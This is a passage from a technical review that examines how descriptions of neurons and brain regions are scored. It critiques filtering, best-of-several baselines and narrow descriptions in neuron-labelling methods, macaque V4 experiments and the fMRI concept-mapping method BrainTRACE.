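| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.44 / −0.08 | 0.95 / 4.98 | 0.96 / 4.62 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.53 / 0.12 | 0.78 / 1.29 | 0.89 / 1.67 |
| DINO ViT-S/8, ImageNet | 0.59 / 0.37 | 0.95 / 4.59 | 0.73 / 2.70 |
| DenseNet-161, Places365 | 0.56 / 0.44 | 0.82 / 2.52 | 0.85 / 2.21 |
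| ResNet-50, Places365 | 0.65 / 1.11 | 0.92 / 3.73 | 0.94 / 3.54 |

MILAN is clearly last, but which method is first depends on the score. INVERT has the higher AUC on four networks and ties on a fifth, while CLIP-Dissect has the higher mean activation difference on five. Kopf and colleagues point out that INVERT may have an unfair advantage on AUC because it chooses its labels by maximising an AUC. Most of the gaps between INVERT and CLIP-Dissect are too small to mean much with 50 neurons. The AUC differs clearly only on ViT-B/16, where both scores favour INVERT, and on DINO ViT-S/8, where both favour CLIP-Dissect.

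A fourth method, FALCON, normally describes only neurons that pass its own filter, which left just 7, 5 and 15 neurons in three layers of ResNet-18. Kopf and colleagues turned the filter off so that every method described the same random neurons, which keeps a method from scoring well just by skipping the hard ones. FALCON's AUC was then close to 0.5. When they ran all four methods on the few neurons that FALCON had selected, FALCON still did worse than CLIP-Dissect and INVERT.

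### How SIEVE chooses and tests descriptions

Ji and colleagues build filtering into their method, which they call SIEVE. It filters the neurons first and the descriptions later.

They first select neurons with a clear preference. For each neuron, they divide the 99th percentile of its responses to a set of photographs by the median response, and keep the neuron if the ratio is above 10. A neuron with a median of 0.1 and a 99th percentile of 2 has a ratio of 20, so they keep it. One with a median of 0.5 and the same 99th percentile has a ratio of 4, so they drop it because its strongest responses don't stand out much from its ordinary ones.

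They then group the crops from the neuron's most activating images, starting with each crop in its own group and repeatedly merging the most similar groups. They choose the number of groups using the *silhouette score*, which is high when crops are close to others in their own group and far from those in the nearest other group.

For each group, the method averages CLIP's ratings of each phrase over the crops and keeps the two highest-rated phrases, so a neuron with three groups gets six descriptions. It then tests each phrase on images from Stable Diffusion and discards the descriptions with below-average activation rates.

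The paper doesn't give the number of images generated per description. For neuron 162, the rates of 98% and 26% would fit 49 and 13 passes out of 50 images. If the true rate were 80%, chance alone would give the measured rate a standard error of about six percentage points with 50 images and about 13 points with ten.

### Why 86% against 58% is hard to interpret

On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, SIEVE's descriptions had an average activation rate of 86%, compared with 58% for the best competing method, CLIP-Dissect. The table also gives a second score, which Ji and colleagues calculated on output neurons by using CLIP to measure how close each description is to the true class name. DnD and WWW are two other labelling methods.

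| Method | Average activation rate, second-to-last layer | Similarity to true class name, output layer |
|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 45.0% | 0.707 |
| MILAN | 46.1% | 0.719 |
| FALCON | 46.3% | 0.703 |
| WWW | 50.2% | 0.771 |
| DnD | 51.5% | 0.760 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 57.9% | 0.787 |
| SIEVE without the final filter | 72.9% | 0.766 |
| SIEVE | 86.3% | 0.791 |

SIEVE's 28-point lead in activation rate almost disappears when the correct answer is known. In that test, SIEVE is level with CLIP-Dissect, and CLIP-Dissect is slightly ahead (0.794 to 0.785) with a different list of phrases. SIEVE might still be better on hidden neurons, which often respond to parts and textures that a single class name doesn't cover, but some of the 28-point lead could come from the filter.

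Discarding every description that scores below the average raises the average of the rest, unless all the descriptions score the same. Suppose four descriptions have activation rates of 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, which average 0.6. Discarding the first two raises the average to 0.85, although no description has improved. If another method produced four descriptions with the same rates and they were not filtered, it would appear to be 25 percentage points worse.

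It matters whether Ji and colleagues also filtered the rival methods' descriptions, but they don't say. They describe the filter as part of calculating the average activation rate, which they say can evaluate any labelling method. That suggests they filtered every method's descriptions. But they also present verification as a component of SIEVE and report SIEVE's score without it, which suggests they may not have filtered the rivals' descriptions.

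Kopf and colleagues measured an AUC of only 0.44 for MILAN on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, slightly worse than chance. But if 46% of the images generated from its descriptions passed the top-1% threshold and the rest ranked no differently from ordinary photographs, the AUC would be about 0.73. Filtering out MILAN's worst descriptions could explain part of the discrepancy, as could differences in the version of MILAN, the prompts or the choice of neurons.

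If the rivals' scores are unfiltered, it is fairer to compare CLIP-Dissect's 57.9% with the 72.9% that SIEVE reached without the filter, which cuts SIEVE's lead to 15 points. Even that may overstate the lead, because SIEVE describes only the neurons with a clear preference, and Ji and colleagues don't say whether the rivals' averages cover the same neurons.

They also removed the other components one at a time. Without the selection of neurons, the average activation rate fell from 86.3% to 77.9%, and without the grouping of crops it fell to 81.5%. With none of the three components it was 45.6%. Changing the cut-off for the ratio from 10 to other values between 4 and 12 changed the result by less than one point.

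The filter appears to remove bad descriptions. On output neurons, it raised the similarity to the true class name from 0.766 to 0.791, an increase that nothing in the filter guarantees. Filtering makes sense when the aim is a short list of trustworthy descriptions. But the cut-off is relative, so it also removes good descriptions from a strong set and keeps poor ones from a weak set. If four descriptions had rates of 0.01, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.08, the filter would keep the last.

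The average score of filtered descriptions is more informative when reported with the share that passed the filter. A method that keeps 90% of its descriptions, with an average score of 80%, is probably more useful than one that keeps 20% with an average of 90%. Researchers can also score the remaining descriptions on newly generated images, since some will have passed the first time by luck. To rank methods fairly, they would apply the same filter to all of them or to none.

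### The best of several tries

Selecting among a description's images can raise a score even more than filtering the descriptions. A random photograph has a 5% chance of being above the 95th percentile, so the chance that at least one of *k* independent photographs is above it is 1 − 0.95^*k*, or 54% for 15 photographs.

| Threshold | 1 image | 5 images | 15 images | 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
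| 90th percentile | 10% | 41% | 79% | 99% |
| 95th percentile | 5% | 23% | 54% | 92% |
| 99th percentile | 1% | 5% | 14% | 39% |

Rotating and shifting each photograph adds more tries. If this were equivalent to just two independent tries per photograph, the chance that at least one try with 15 photographs would pass the 95th percentile would be 79%.

The same thing happens when a researcher tries many descriptions and keeps the one with the strongest responses. In the search by Zaigrajew and colleagues, "cab" scored highest on five images but barely above chance on new ones. Scoring the chosen description on new images, as they did, removes this advantage. The macaque study had no such second round and used the same responses both to choose which version of each image to keep and to score the description.

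### What the macaque percentages compare

Lad and colleagues generated 15 images for each hypothesis and reported that 96.1% of V4 neurons passed the 95th percentile, compared with 8.8% for random photographs after the same kind of spatial search. The 8.8% is surprisingly low if it is also based on the best of 15 images, because the best of 15 independent photographs should give at least 54% even before the search. All twelve random figures in their results, for both areas and both kinds of hypothesis, are well below that level.

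So the random column almost certainly doesn't show the best of 15. It might show a single photograph per neuron or the median of several. The V4 figures of 33.2%, 8.8% and 0.0% look more like medians. A single photograph would exceed the 99th percentile 1% of the time without a search, and more often with a search. The median of several searched photographs could often exceed the 90th percentile but would seldom reach the 99th.

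Lad and colleagues are also unclear about how they scored the generated images. The caption to their results table refers to each neuron's "best" generated image, but the caption to the figure of V4 responses refers to the "median percentile". Their methods section explains that they kept the best version of each image after the search, but not how they combined the 15 images into one score or how many random photographs they used. The code might settle the matter, but their project page listed it as "coming soon" in June 2026.

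If both columns are medians, the comparison is fair and the result is stronger than the caption implies. For 96.1% of V4 neurons, at least eight of the 15 images would have passed the 95th percentile, rather than at least one. The failures of V1 neurons on the suppression test would also be less severe, since up to seven images might have passed for each neuron that failed.

If the generated column shows the best of 15 and the random column doesn't, the comparison exaggerates the success of the descriptions. The fair baseline at the 95th percentile would be at least 54%, or about 75% if each random photograph had an 8.8% chance of passing after the search. The descriptions would still beat that baseline, but most of the evidence would come from the 99th percentile, which 84.4% of V4 neurons passed. The best of 15 random photographs would pass that threshold about 14% of the time before the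 search.

If the figures describe the best of 15 generated images, the suppressive hypotheses in V1 would compare worst with random photographs. They brought 59.5% of neurons below the 10th percentile, whereas the most suppressive of 15 random photographs should do so for 79%. The generated images would then have to be less suppressive than random photographs for many neurons. This is possible, since 15 images from one bad description can all fail together, but the result is easier to explain if the figures are medians.

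On balance, the numbers fit medians in both columns better than the word "best", but the published description isn't enough to confirm this. With the percentile of every image for every neuron, readers could calculate either statistic and settle the question.

### Building a matched baseline

The ideal baseline differs from the test only in that its images don't come from the unit's description. The simplest requirement is that both use the same number of images and the same statistic. If the score uses the best of 15 test images, the baseline should use the best of 15 controls, so that a description can't pass just because it was tested with more images. Scores that use all the images, such as the AUC or the median percentile, are less sensitive to the number of images.

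If the test images go through a spatial search, the controls should go through the same search, as the random photographs did in the macaque study. With equal numbers of test and control images, the search alone cannot explain a stronger response to the test images.

Images that the same generator makes from unrelated prompts can control for the generator's style, which photographs can't. Lad and colleagues could use Gemini to caption random photographs in the same exhaustive style and Imagen to generate new images from the captions. If images from a neuron's own description still did better, neither the generator's style nor a digital twin's general tendency to overestimate responses to generated images could explain the difference.

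Captions of random photographs describe whole scenes, while a feature hypothesis describes one prominent feature with a definite size, colour and background. Prompts made from hypotheses might therefore produce bolder, simpler images that drive most V4 neurons well. The best control is a set of images made from another neuron's description. Gemini would have written both descriptions with the same instructions, and Imagen would have generated both sets of images, so the sets would differ mainly in which neuron they were meant for. A description that beats this baseline must contain something more specific than a high-contrast object that visual neurons in general respond to.

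The random class names that Kopf and colleagues used are a baseline of this kind for output neurons. The paragraphs written for other voxels were the equivalent baseline in the language experiment by Antonello and colleagues.

In the macaque study, this baseline wouldn't require any new images. The 205 excitatory hypotheses for V4 already have 15 images each, or 3,075 in total, and the twin could predict every neuron's response to all of them. Each neuron would then have one score for its own description and 204 for the others. If the descriptions contained nothing specific to their neurons, a neuron's own description would rank first about once in 205 times, and its average rank would be 103.

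Ranks would be more informative than a pass or fail, because some V4 neurons have nearly the same preferences. A correct description of a neuron that prefers eye-like patterns could still easily rank second or third, behind the descriptions of similar neurons. A description that ranked 80th would probably be too vague to identify the neuron, even if its images passed the 95th percentile.

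## Which wrong descriptions a high score can hide

A description can score higher than the descriptions of neighbouring units and still leave out most of what drives its own unit. The test images are all generated from the description, so they can't show what else drives the unit. Some control photographs may also drive it, but the usual scores combine the controls into a single baseline, so a strong response to an unexpected photograph goes unnoticed.

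### Owls, birds and animals

Suppose an artificial neuron outputs 1 for every photograph that shows a bird and 0 for the rest. In a collection of 10,000 photographs, 500 show birds, and only 25 of those show owls. A labelling method happens to pick mostly owls as examples and describes the neuron as "owl".

Every owl activates the neuron, so "owl" has a perfect activation rate. Its coverage is 25 ÷ 500, or 5%. Its correlation with the neuron's output over the whole collection is also low. For two yes-or-no quantities, the correlation is

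*r* = (*b* − *uf*) ÷ √(*u*(1 − *u*) × *f*(1 − *f*)),

where *u* is the share of photographs that activate the neuron, *f* is the share that fit the description, and *b* is the share that do both. Here *u* is 0.05, while *f* and *b* are both 0.0025, so *r* is about 0.22.

"Owl" is too narrow. If 2,000 of the photographs show animals, "animal" is too broad, because it fits 1,500 that don't activate the neuron. A description can also name only one of several unrelated features. Suppose a second neuron responds to both birds and bridges, the collection has 250 photographs of each, and someone describes the neuron as "bird".

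| What activates the neuron | Description | Activation rate | Coverage | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 birds | Bird | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 500 birds | Owl (too narrow) | 100% | 5% | 0.22 |
| 500 birds | Animal (too broad) | 25% | 100% | 0.46 |
| 250 birds, 250 bridges | Bird (one of two features) | 100% | 50% | 0.70 |

The activation rate falls only when the description is too broad. Coverage falls when the description is too narrow or leaves out a feature, and the correlation falls in all three cases. A real description can be wrong in two ways at once. For example, "flying animal" would miss perched birds and include bats.

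AUC and the mean activation difference can't distinguish "owl" from "bird" either. The generated images of owls and birds all produce an output of 1, and the researcher compares both sets with the same control photographs. If the whole collection serves as the control and ties count as half, both descriptions get an AUC of 0.975 and a mean activation difference of 4.4.

### What the generator draws for "animal"

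The 25% activation rate for "animal" comes from the photographs. In a test with generated images, the result depends on which animals the generator draws.

| Birds among the generated animals | Activation rate | Chance that at least one of 15 images activates the neuron | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% | 0.975 |
| One in four | 25% | 99% | 0.60 |
| None | 0% | 0% | 0.475 |

For the same neuron, the description "animal" would look perfect if the generator favoured birds and worthless if it favoured dogs. In the middle row, the activation rate and AUC reveal the problem, but a score based on the best of 15 images almost certainly wouldn't.

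The researcher can reduce this dependence by having a language model list many kinds of animal, generating the same number of images of each, and reporting the responses for each kind separately. In the macaque study, Gemini had to vary whatever the hypothesis left open, which helps for the same reason. But a single score per neuron can't show which variants failed.

### Testing only what fits

Peter Wason demonstrated this problem in an experiment published in 1960. He told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. After each set, he told them whether it fitted. Many people guessed "even numbers going up by two", tried sets such as 8, 10, 12, and heard "yes" every time. The rule was any three increasing numbers. Every set that fitted their guess also fitted the rule, so they could only learn that their guess was too narrow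 by trying a set that didn't fit it, such as 1, 2, 3.

According to *Sensible reasoning in two tasks*, later studies mostly agreed with Wason that people try to confirm a favourite guess without considering alternatives. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that much of this confirmation bias is a *positive test strategy*, meaning that people tend to test cases they expect, or already know, to have the property in question. This differs from avoiding evidence against a guess, because a positive test can fail. For example, if a neuron is described as responding to "animal", every generated image of a dog that leaves it inactive is evidence against that description.

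Klayman and Ha showed that positive testing is often sensible, particularly when the property is rare and the guess covers about as many cases as the truth. Suppose "flying animal" fits 500 of the photographs, made up of 400 birds in flight and 100 bats and insects, but misses 100 perched birds. A photograph that fits the description contradicts it 20% of the time, while one that doesn't fit contradicts it only about 1% of the time (100 in 9,500). Testing flying animals therefore finds the mistake much faster.

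The strategy fails when everything that fits the guess also fits the truth, as with "owl" and with "even numbers going up by two". Showing more owls will never reveal the error, but showing random photographs without owls can. About 5% of these show other birds, so 62 photographs would give a 95% chance of including at least one. If the neuron responded to only one photograph in a thousand, the same chance would require about 3,000. Showing that many is easy with an artificial neuron but takes up much of a recording session with an animal.

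Descriptions of visual units are especially likely to be too narrow, because they usually come from a handful of the most activating images. Anything those images share by chance can end up in the description.

The researcher can also run a positive test by starting with images known to drive the unit and checking how many fit the description. Only 5% would fit "owl", which exposes the error, but all of them would fit "animal", so the two kinds of test catch different mistakes.

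### Two checks on the scores

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Tuomas Oikarinen, Ge Yan and Tsui-Wei Weng tested whether 18 scores can detect descriptions that are too narrow or too broad. For each neuron, they started with a correct or best-fitting description and labels showing which inputs matched it.

The *missing-labels test* randomly removes half of the positive labels, as if the description had become too narrow. The *extra-labels test* adds positive labels to random inputs until there are twice as many, as if the description had become too broad. A good score should fall in both tests. To pass, a score must fall by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of neurons in each test. This must hold both for real neurons from vision and language models and for simulated neurons that match their descriptions perfectly.

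The table shows how often some of the scores fell for real neurons. *F1* is the harmonic mean of the activation rate and coverage, so it is high only if both are high.

| Score | Fell when labels were missing | Fell when there were extra labels | Passed both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation rate | 46% | 100% | No |
| Coverage | 99% | 0% | No |
| AUC, as Kopf and colleagues define it | 53% | 100% | No |
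| Mean activation difference | 60% | 99% | No |
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | Yes |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | Yes |

Three other scores passed: cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve, and *intersection over union*, which is the number of inputs that both fit the description and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do either.

AUC fails the missing-labels test because most neurons respond to few inputs. If a simulated neuron responds to one image in 1,000, removing half the labels moves half of the images it responds to into the comparison group, where they make up about one image in 2,000. The images that are still labelled outrank nearly everything else, so the AUC falls only from 1 to 0.99975. For a neuron that responds to one image in ten, it falls by 0.026, which is enough to notice. The mean activation difference has the same weakness, because a few strong responses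 barely change the average of a large group.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng also used real subcategories and broader categories from WordNet, a database of word meanings, because random deletion might be a poor model of an error like "owl" for "bird". The results were similar. With real subcategories, AUC fell for 54% of neurons and the mean activation difference for 52%, while the correlation fell for all of them.

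When the test images come from a generator, it is partly an advantage for a score to be insensitive to missing labels. Some control photographs will contain the described feature without being labelled, and a score that reacted strongly to this would underrate correct descriptions. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng therefore don't object to using AUC or the mean activation difference, but they advise against relying on either alone. They suggest combining a score from generated images with a measure of coverage, as Jing Huang and colleagues did for language models in 2023. The combination needs some care, because the activation rate then comes from generated images and the coverage from existing ones.

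The correlation avoids that mismatch but needs a label for every image in a collection. A common shortcut is to label equal numbers of top-activating and random images. This shortcut made the correlation fail the extra-labels test, because it overrepresents top images so heavily that the correlation behaves much like coverage. Correcting for the uneven sampling would fix this.

A score can pass both tests and still be flawed. Cosine similarity passed, but adding 1 to every activation of a set of neurons left it almost unable to distinguish right descriptions from wrong ones, even though such a shift has no functional importance. The shift doesn't change the correlation, which also did best at identifying correct descriptions of neurons with known functions.

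### An AUC of 0.95 and a correlation of 0.047

LINE's average AUC of 0.95 is close to perfect, but its correlation of 0.047 accounts for only about 0.2% of the variation in a neuron's responses. Zaigrajew and colleagues' table shows the correlation as 0.47 because it uses units of a tenth.

They added the correlation because AUC fails the missing-labels test. LINE ranked first, and from this they concluded that its labels match the full range of a neuron's activations. The ranking is useful, but a correlation of 0.047 is far too low to support that conclusion. The description, the similarity model and the neuron could each be responsible for the low correlation.

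Much of the gap arises because the described things are rare. A label like "hen" can't predict how the neuron's responses vary among the many photographs without a hen. If a share *q* of photographs shows the described feature, and those photographs produce responses *d* standard deviations higher on average, the correlation is roughly *d*√(*q*(1 − *q*)). If *d* is 3.71, LINE's mean activation difference, and a typical described feature is about as common as one ImageNet class (*q* = 0.001), the correlation would be about 0.12, even with perfect labels.

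For the three networks trained on ImageNet, the measured correlations were 38% to 49% of what this formula gives. Some of that shortfall may come from SigLIP, the model that rated how well each photograph fits the description. Its ratings vary even among photographs that don't show the feature, which adds noise. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng measured how well the correlation separates correct descriptions from incorrect ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Replacing the true labels with SigLIP's lowered the result from 1.00 to 0.97 for single ImageNet classes, and from 0.94 to 0.70 when they included broader categories. SigLIP therefore seems to label specific classes such as "hen" reasonably well, but broader categories such as "animal" less accurately. The rest of the shortfall could arise because generated images drive the neurons more strongly than photographs of the same things do.

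Other results from the same experiments suggest that the descriptions are also too narrow.

| Descriptions | AUC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Best ImageNet class name, before LINE's search | 0.90 | 0.045 |
| LINE's final description | 0.95 | 0.047 |
| LINE's three best descriptions joined with "and" | 0.96 | 0.072 |

The search raised the AUC but hardly changed the correlation, and the class name had the higher correlation for three of the six networks. LINE searches for whatever activates the neuron most, so its search doesn't favor descriptions with better coverage. Joining three descriptions raised the correlation by half but hardly changed the AUC, as one would expect if each description had covered only part of what drives the neuron. But the three are sometimes synonyms, and in those cases the gain might come from averaging out SigLIP's noise.

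DnD, one of the rival methods, had a bug in its code that affected two of the six networks. On the other four, its average AUC was only 0.83, compared with LINE's 0.95, but its correlation was slightly higher, at 0.058 against 0.056. Zaigrajew and colleagues criticize DnD for overly broad descriptions, such as "various perched creatures". The invented description "animal" shows a similar pattern, with a worse activation rate than "owl" but a better correlation.

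### Units with several features

A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called *polysemantic*. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng treat a description of just one of those things as too narrow, and it does affect the scores in the same way as other narrow descriptions. A narrow description like "owl" can be fixed by using a more general word, but this doesn't work for a neuron that responds to birds and bridges. No natural word covers both and little else, so a more general description, such as "outdoor scene", would be too broad.

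A search for the strongest response tends to concentrate on one feature. For neuron 1255, LINE found "weightlifting" and kept proposing variations on it, such as "heavy bar" and "weight bar". "Pool table" had scored higher than any of them, and Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that the search neglected features like this. LINE's final step, which summarises the best descriptions, produced "table-based exercise". Images generated from that phrase activated the neuron less than those for "pool table", perhaps because the phrase combines two separate features in one unlikely scene.

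In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025), Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues write several descriptions for each unit. They tested the method on language models. For each unit, PRISM takes 1,000 text passages spread across the top 1% of activations, which gives more variety than taking only the passages with the highest activations. It sorts them into five groups by meaning, and a language model describes each group. An earlier study had labelled one neuron in GPT-2 XL as possibly having a single meaning, but PRISM gave it descriptions about quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

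The researchers then generated text from each description and calculated the AUC. For GPT-2 XL, the best of each neuron's five descriptions averaged 0.85, but the average across all five was only 0.65. An earlier method that writes a single description scored 0.64. The 0.85 partly reflects picking the best of five, because when the researchers gave neurons descriptions written for other neurons, the best of five averaged 0.65 and the overall average was 0.52. The real descriptions clearly contain information about their neurons, but many of the extra ones seem to be weak.

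PRISM always makes five groups, even for a unit with one feature. The researchers therefore measure how similar the five descriptions are, and treat a unit with very similar descriptions as having one meaning. Neither that similarity nor the AUC measures what share of the features driving the unit the descriptions cover. PRISM could describe five features of a ten-feature unit well and miss the other five.

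The same approach could work for images, since Ji and colleagues already group image crops. But their filter could keep an excellent description of one feature a neuron responds to and discard a mediocre description of another.

### Finding what the description misses

The most direct way to measure coverage is to test the description on photographs that drew strong responses but weren't used to write it. For each macaque neuron, the top 1% of the screened photographs contains about 12,000 images, and the description was based on only 15 of them. A researcher could draw 100 of the others at random and have people or a vision-language model judge whether the description fits each one. That would estimate coverage to within about ten percentage points. The photographs that don't fit are the most useful, since they may show a feature the description leaves out.

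Coverage, the share of a unit's strongly activating images that fit the description, depends on the image collection and on what counts as strong activation. More than a tenth of ImageNet's classes are dog breeds, so "dog" would have higher coverage there than in a collection of street scenes. Coverage can also be high among the top 0.01% of images and low among the top 5%, so it makes sense to report it at several cutoffs.

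Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found that the highest activations account for only a very small part of a neuron's causal effect. Lower activations often come from very different inputs, which the top images don't reliably predict. A description that fits the top images perfectly can therefore miss most of what the neuron does.

One proposal is to describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts. An invented example is 1.0 × "bird" + 0.4 × "kite" + 0.2 × "aeroplane". This graded hypothesis predicts how large a response will be as well as whether there will be one. A researcher could generate images of birds, kites and aeroplanes and check whether the average responses have roughly these proportions. The description "bird" alone would pass the usual test but would wrongly predict no response to kites.

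*Beyond Top Activations* (2025) compares such descriptions by using them to predict responses to 10,000 unseen images and correlating the predictions with the actual responses. The images must be new because a description that sums enough terms could fit almost any set of responses it was built from. One type of description divides a neuron's activations into bands and describes each band separately, so it covers weak responses too.

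Every description also implies that images without the feature will draw weak responses, and the researcher can test that by generating near misses, such as sparrows, parrots and cats for "owl". A strong response to the sparrows would show that the description is too narrow. In the macaque study, neither the excitatory nor the suppressive hypotheses describe the responses between the two extremes, where nearly all of the 1.2 million photographs lie.

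For neurons in an animal, researchers could reuse the recordings behind the digital twins and have a similarity model rate how well each photograph fits a neuron's description. Most of these photographs were shown only once, so noise would lower the correlation between these ratings and the neuron's responses. Some ordinary photographs would also seem to drive the neuron strongly because they happened to coincide with a burst of spikes. A better test would be to use the twin to find photographs that should drive the neuron strongly but don't fit its description, then show each one to the animal several times.

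## Separating the described feature from what accompanies it

Pictures of surfing nearly always show water, a person and a crouched, balancing pose. A brain region that responds to any one of these will respond strongly to pictures of surfing, so it will pass a test of the description "surfing" however many new pictures the researcher generates. Random control images won't reveal the mistake, because few of them show someone balancing over water.

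In *MindSimulator*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated brain responses to pictures of particular concepts, including surfing, to find regions that respond to each one. When Golbari and colleagues tested a surfing region found in this way, it responded about as strongly to related pictures without surfing. They think it probably responds to water, people or body pose.

### Building the comparison images

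BrainTRACE, a method from Golbari and colleagues, uses the Natural Scenes Dataset, which contains fMRI scans of eight people who each looked at about 10,000 photographs. The researchers analysed the scans of the four people who completed every session. GPT-5 supplied a list of 260 concepts, and BrainTRACE builds three sets of images for each concept.

*Positive images* show the concept. A language model writes varied prompts, from which the generator FLUX.2 makes 200 images for finding a region and another 100 for evaluating it.

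*Semantic negatives* show things related to the concept but not the concept itself. The language model names ten related things and writes ten prompts for each. For surfing, the related things include a man fishing, a beach and a wave.

For the *counterfactual edits*, the language model writes ten instructions for removing or replacing the concept in each of 50 positives, and FLUX.2 carries them out. A human face might disappear or become an animal's face. A sign keeps its shape and background, but painted shapes replace its words. Another 20 positives are edited for the evaluation.

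A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, then checks each image for the concept. BrainTRACE discards any negative or edit that still shows the concept, which leaves 80–100 semantic negatives and 400–500 edits, or about eight to ten edits per picture.

Finally, a predictive model estimates each voxel's response to every image. BrainTRACE also searches the photographs that people saw in the scanner for positives and semantic negatives so it can compare the measured responses to the two groups, but the responses to the edited images are all predictions.

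### Three scores for each voxel

The responses are in standard deviations, and 0 is the voxel's average response to the photographs in the dataset. If *r*(*x*) is a voxel's response to image *x*, its activation score is the average over the *n* positive images:

*A* = (1/*n*) Σ *r*(*xᵢ*)

The semantic-negative score subtracts the average response to the ten negatives that drive the voxel most strongly:

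*N* = *A* − (average of *r* over the ten strongest negatives)

The counterfactual score compares each of the *m* edited positives with whichever of its own edits draws the strongest response:

*E* = (1/*m*) Σ [*r*(*xᵢ*) − max *r*(edits of *xᵢ*)]

The specificity score is the average of the last two, *S* = (*N* + *E*) ÷ 2.

Suppose a voxel's average response is 2.0 to surfing and 2.3 to the ten strongest negatives, so *N* is −0.3. If its response to the original pictures is on average 0.8 higher than to their strongest edits, *E* is 0.8 and *S* is 0.25. The voxel counts as specific to surfing, although some pictures without surfing drive it more strongly. Requiring both *N* and *E* to be positive would prevent this.

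To score a region, BrainTRACE averages the responses of its voxels and applies the same formulas. In the main comparisons, a region consists of the 100 highest-ranked voxels, which needn't be next to one another.

### Results on 260 concepts

For one participant, Golbari and colleagues first used activation alone to find a region for each concept, following MindSimulator's approach with their own predictive model. All 260 regions had positive activation scores. On new images, however, 73.4% had negative specificity scores, and the researchers call these regions false positives. The regions for the other concepts, about 69, passed.

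BrainTRACE then ranked voxels by specificity, and reported no region for a concept if the specificity score was negative on the images used to find the region. This time, 38.7% of the concepts passed on new images and 23% failed. BrainTRACE reported no region for the remaining 38%.

These rates are shares of all 260 concepts, so the number of failures fell partly because BrainTRACE reported fewer regions. Among the regions it reported, 37% failed, about half the failure rate of the activation-based regions. The number of passes also rose, from about 69 to about 101, and reporting fewer regions can't explain that. But choosing voxels by specificity should raise their specificity on new images from the same generator, scored with the same predictive model, so the measured scans are a more independent check.

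The table shows specificity for several ways of ranking voxels, averaged over four participants and the top 50 concepts for each ranking. The first two columns are based on predicted responses, and the last on scans that were not used in the ranking.

| How voxels were ranked | Semantic negatives, predicted | Edits, predicted | Semantic negatives, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation, generated images | 0.08 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
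| Activation, photographs (MindSimulator) | −0.44 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| The same, with unsuitable photographs removed | −0.26 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Activation, measured scans | −0.33 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| Specificity, predicted responses only | 0.82 | 1.12 | 0.37 |
| BrainTRACE, all scores combined | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.71 |

BrainTRACE has the highest score on the measured scans, 0.71, but its ranking includes specificity measured on other scans of the same people. Ranking voxels by specificity on predicted responses alone gave a measured score of only 0.37, slightly below the 0.41 for activation with suitable photographs. Ranking by measured specificity alone gave 0.99.

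Specificity in one set of scans carries over well to another, but specificity in predicted responses carries over to scans much less. The predictive model may be wrong about the generated images, or the scanned photographs may offer poor comparisons for some concepts, since the dataset has nearly 200 suitable photographs for some and only a few for others. When measured examples are scarce, BrainTRACE therefore treats strong predicted specificity as a reason to run a new experiment, and it outputs images to use in that experiment.

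The regions also match areas already known to neuroscientists. Of the 100 voxels most specific to body-related concepts, 99% were in areas known to respond to bodies. The figures were 99% for words, 90% for faces and 74% for places. This is a useful check on the whole procedure, but for such broad categories, activation alone might match the known areas just as well. The finer divisions, such as separate patterns for human faces, hands and legs, are more interesting.

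### How a real effect can fail

A region that responds to surfing can still get a negative score, because the response to each positive is compared with the strongest response among about ten edits. Suppose that removing the surfer lowers the response by one standard deviation on average, and that the responses to the edits vary independently around that average, also with a standard deviation of one. The highest of ten such responses is on average 1.54 standard deviations above their mean. The strongest edit would therefore exceed the original by about 0.54, giving a counterfactual score of −0.54, compared with 1 if there were only one edit.

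Real edits of one picture share most of their content, so their responses probably vary less than this. Some of the variation is also informative. If an animal's face activates a region as strongly as a human face does, "human face" is too narrow a description and should fail. But taking the maximum gives a single botched edit a lot of influence. If each edit has a 10% chance of leaving the feature in place and getting past the checker, about 65% of the positives will have at least one such edit among their ten.

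The semantic-negative score can be an even stricter test, because the positives must draw a higher average response than the ten strongest negatives. If the responses to 90 negatives follow a bell curve, those ten average about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean for all 90. In the table, the regions found by MindSimulator's approach score below zero on semantic negatives but have a positive average score on edits.

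Some negatives also contain the concept they are supposed to lack. Golbari and colleagues found this for "sky", "reflection" and "lighting contrast". For example, outdoor scenes meant to lack sky still had large skies, and pictures meant to lack reflections included water or glass. A region that responded perfectly to sky would fail a test that used those outdoor scenes as negatives.

"False positive" here means that a region failed this particular test. The 73.4% figure is good evidence that strong activation alone can't show that a description is correct, but the share of regions that respond to something entirely different from the described feature could be considerably lower.

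The researchers also ran a fairer comparison, in which they scored each BrainTRACE region on its own concept and on a set of unrelated baseline concepts. The *p*-value is

*p* = (1 + baseline concepts that score at least as high) ÷ (1 + all baseline concepts).

Every concept has to outscore its own strongest negatives and edits, so the strict scoring applies to both sides of the comparison. Of 260 pairs of a concept and a participant, 173 reached *p* ≤ 0.05 on generated semantic negatives and 101 on edits. Only 47 did so on measured semantic negatives, which is still more than the roughly 13 expected by chance. Running the same test on the activation-based regions would show how many of their failures come from the strict scoring.

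### Removing an object from a photograph

Zaigrajew and colleagues edited photographs to check some of LINE's labels for a ResNet-50 that classifies scenes. They used Qwen-Image-Edit to remove the object named in a neuron's label from photographs that strongly activated that neuron. Removing a volcano brought one neuron's activation close to zero, and removing a steam train did the same for another. Altering or removing a barometer lowered a third neuron's activation.

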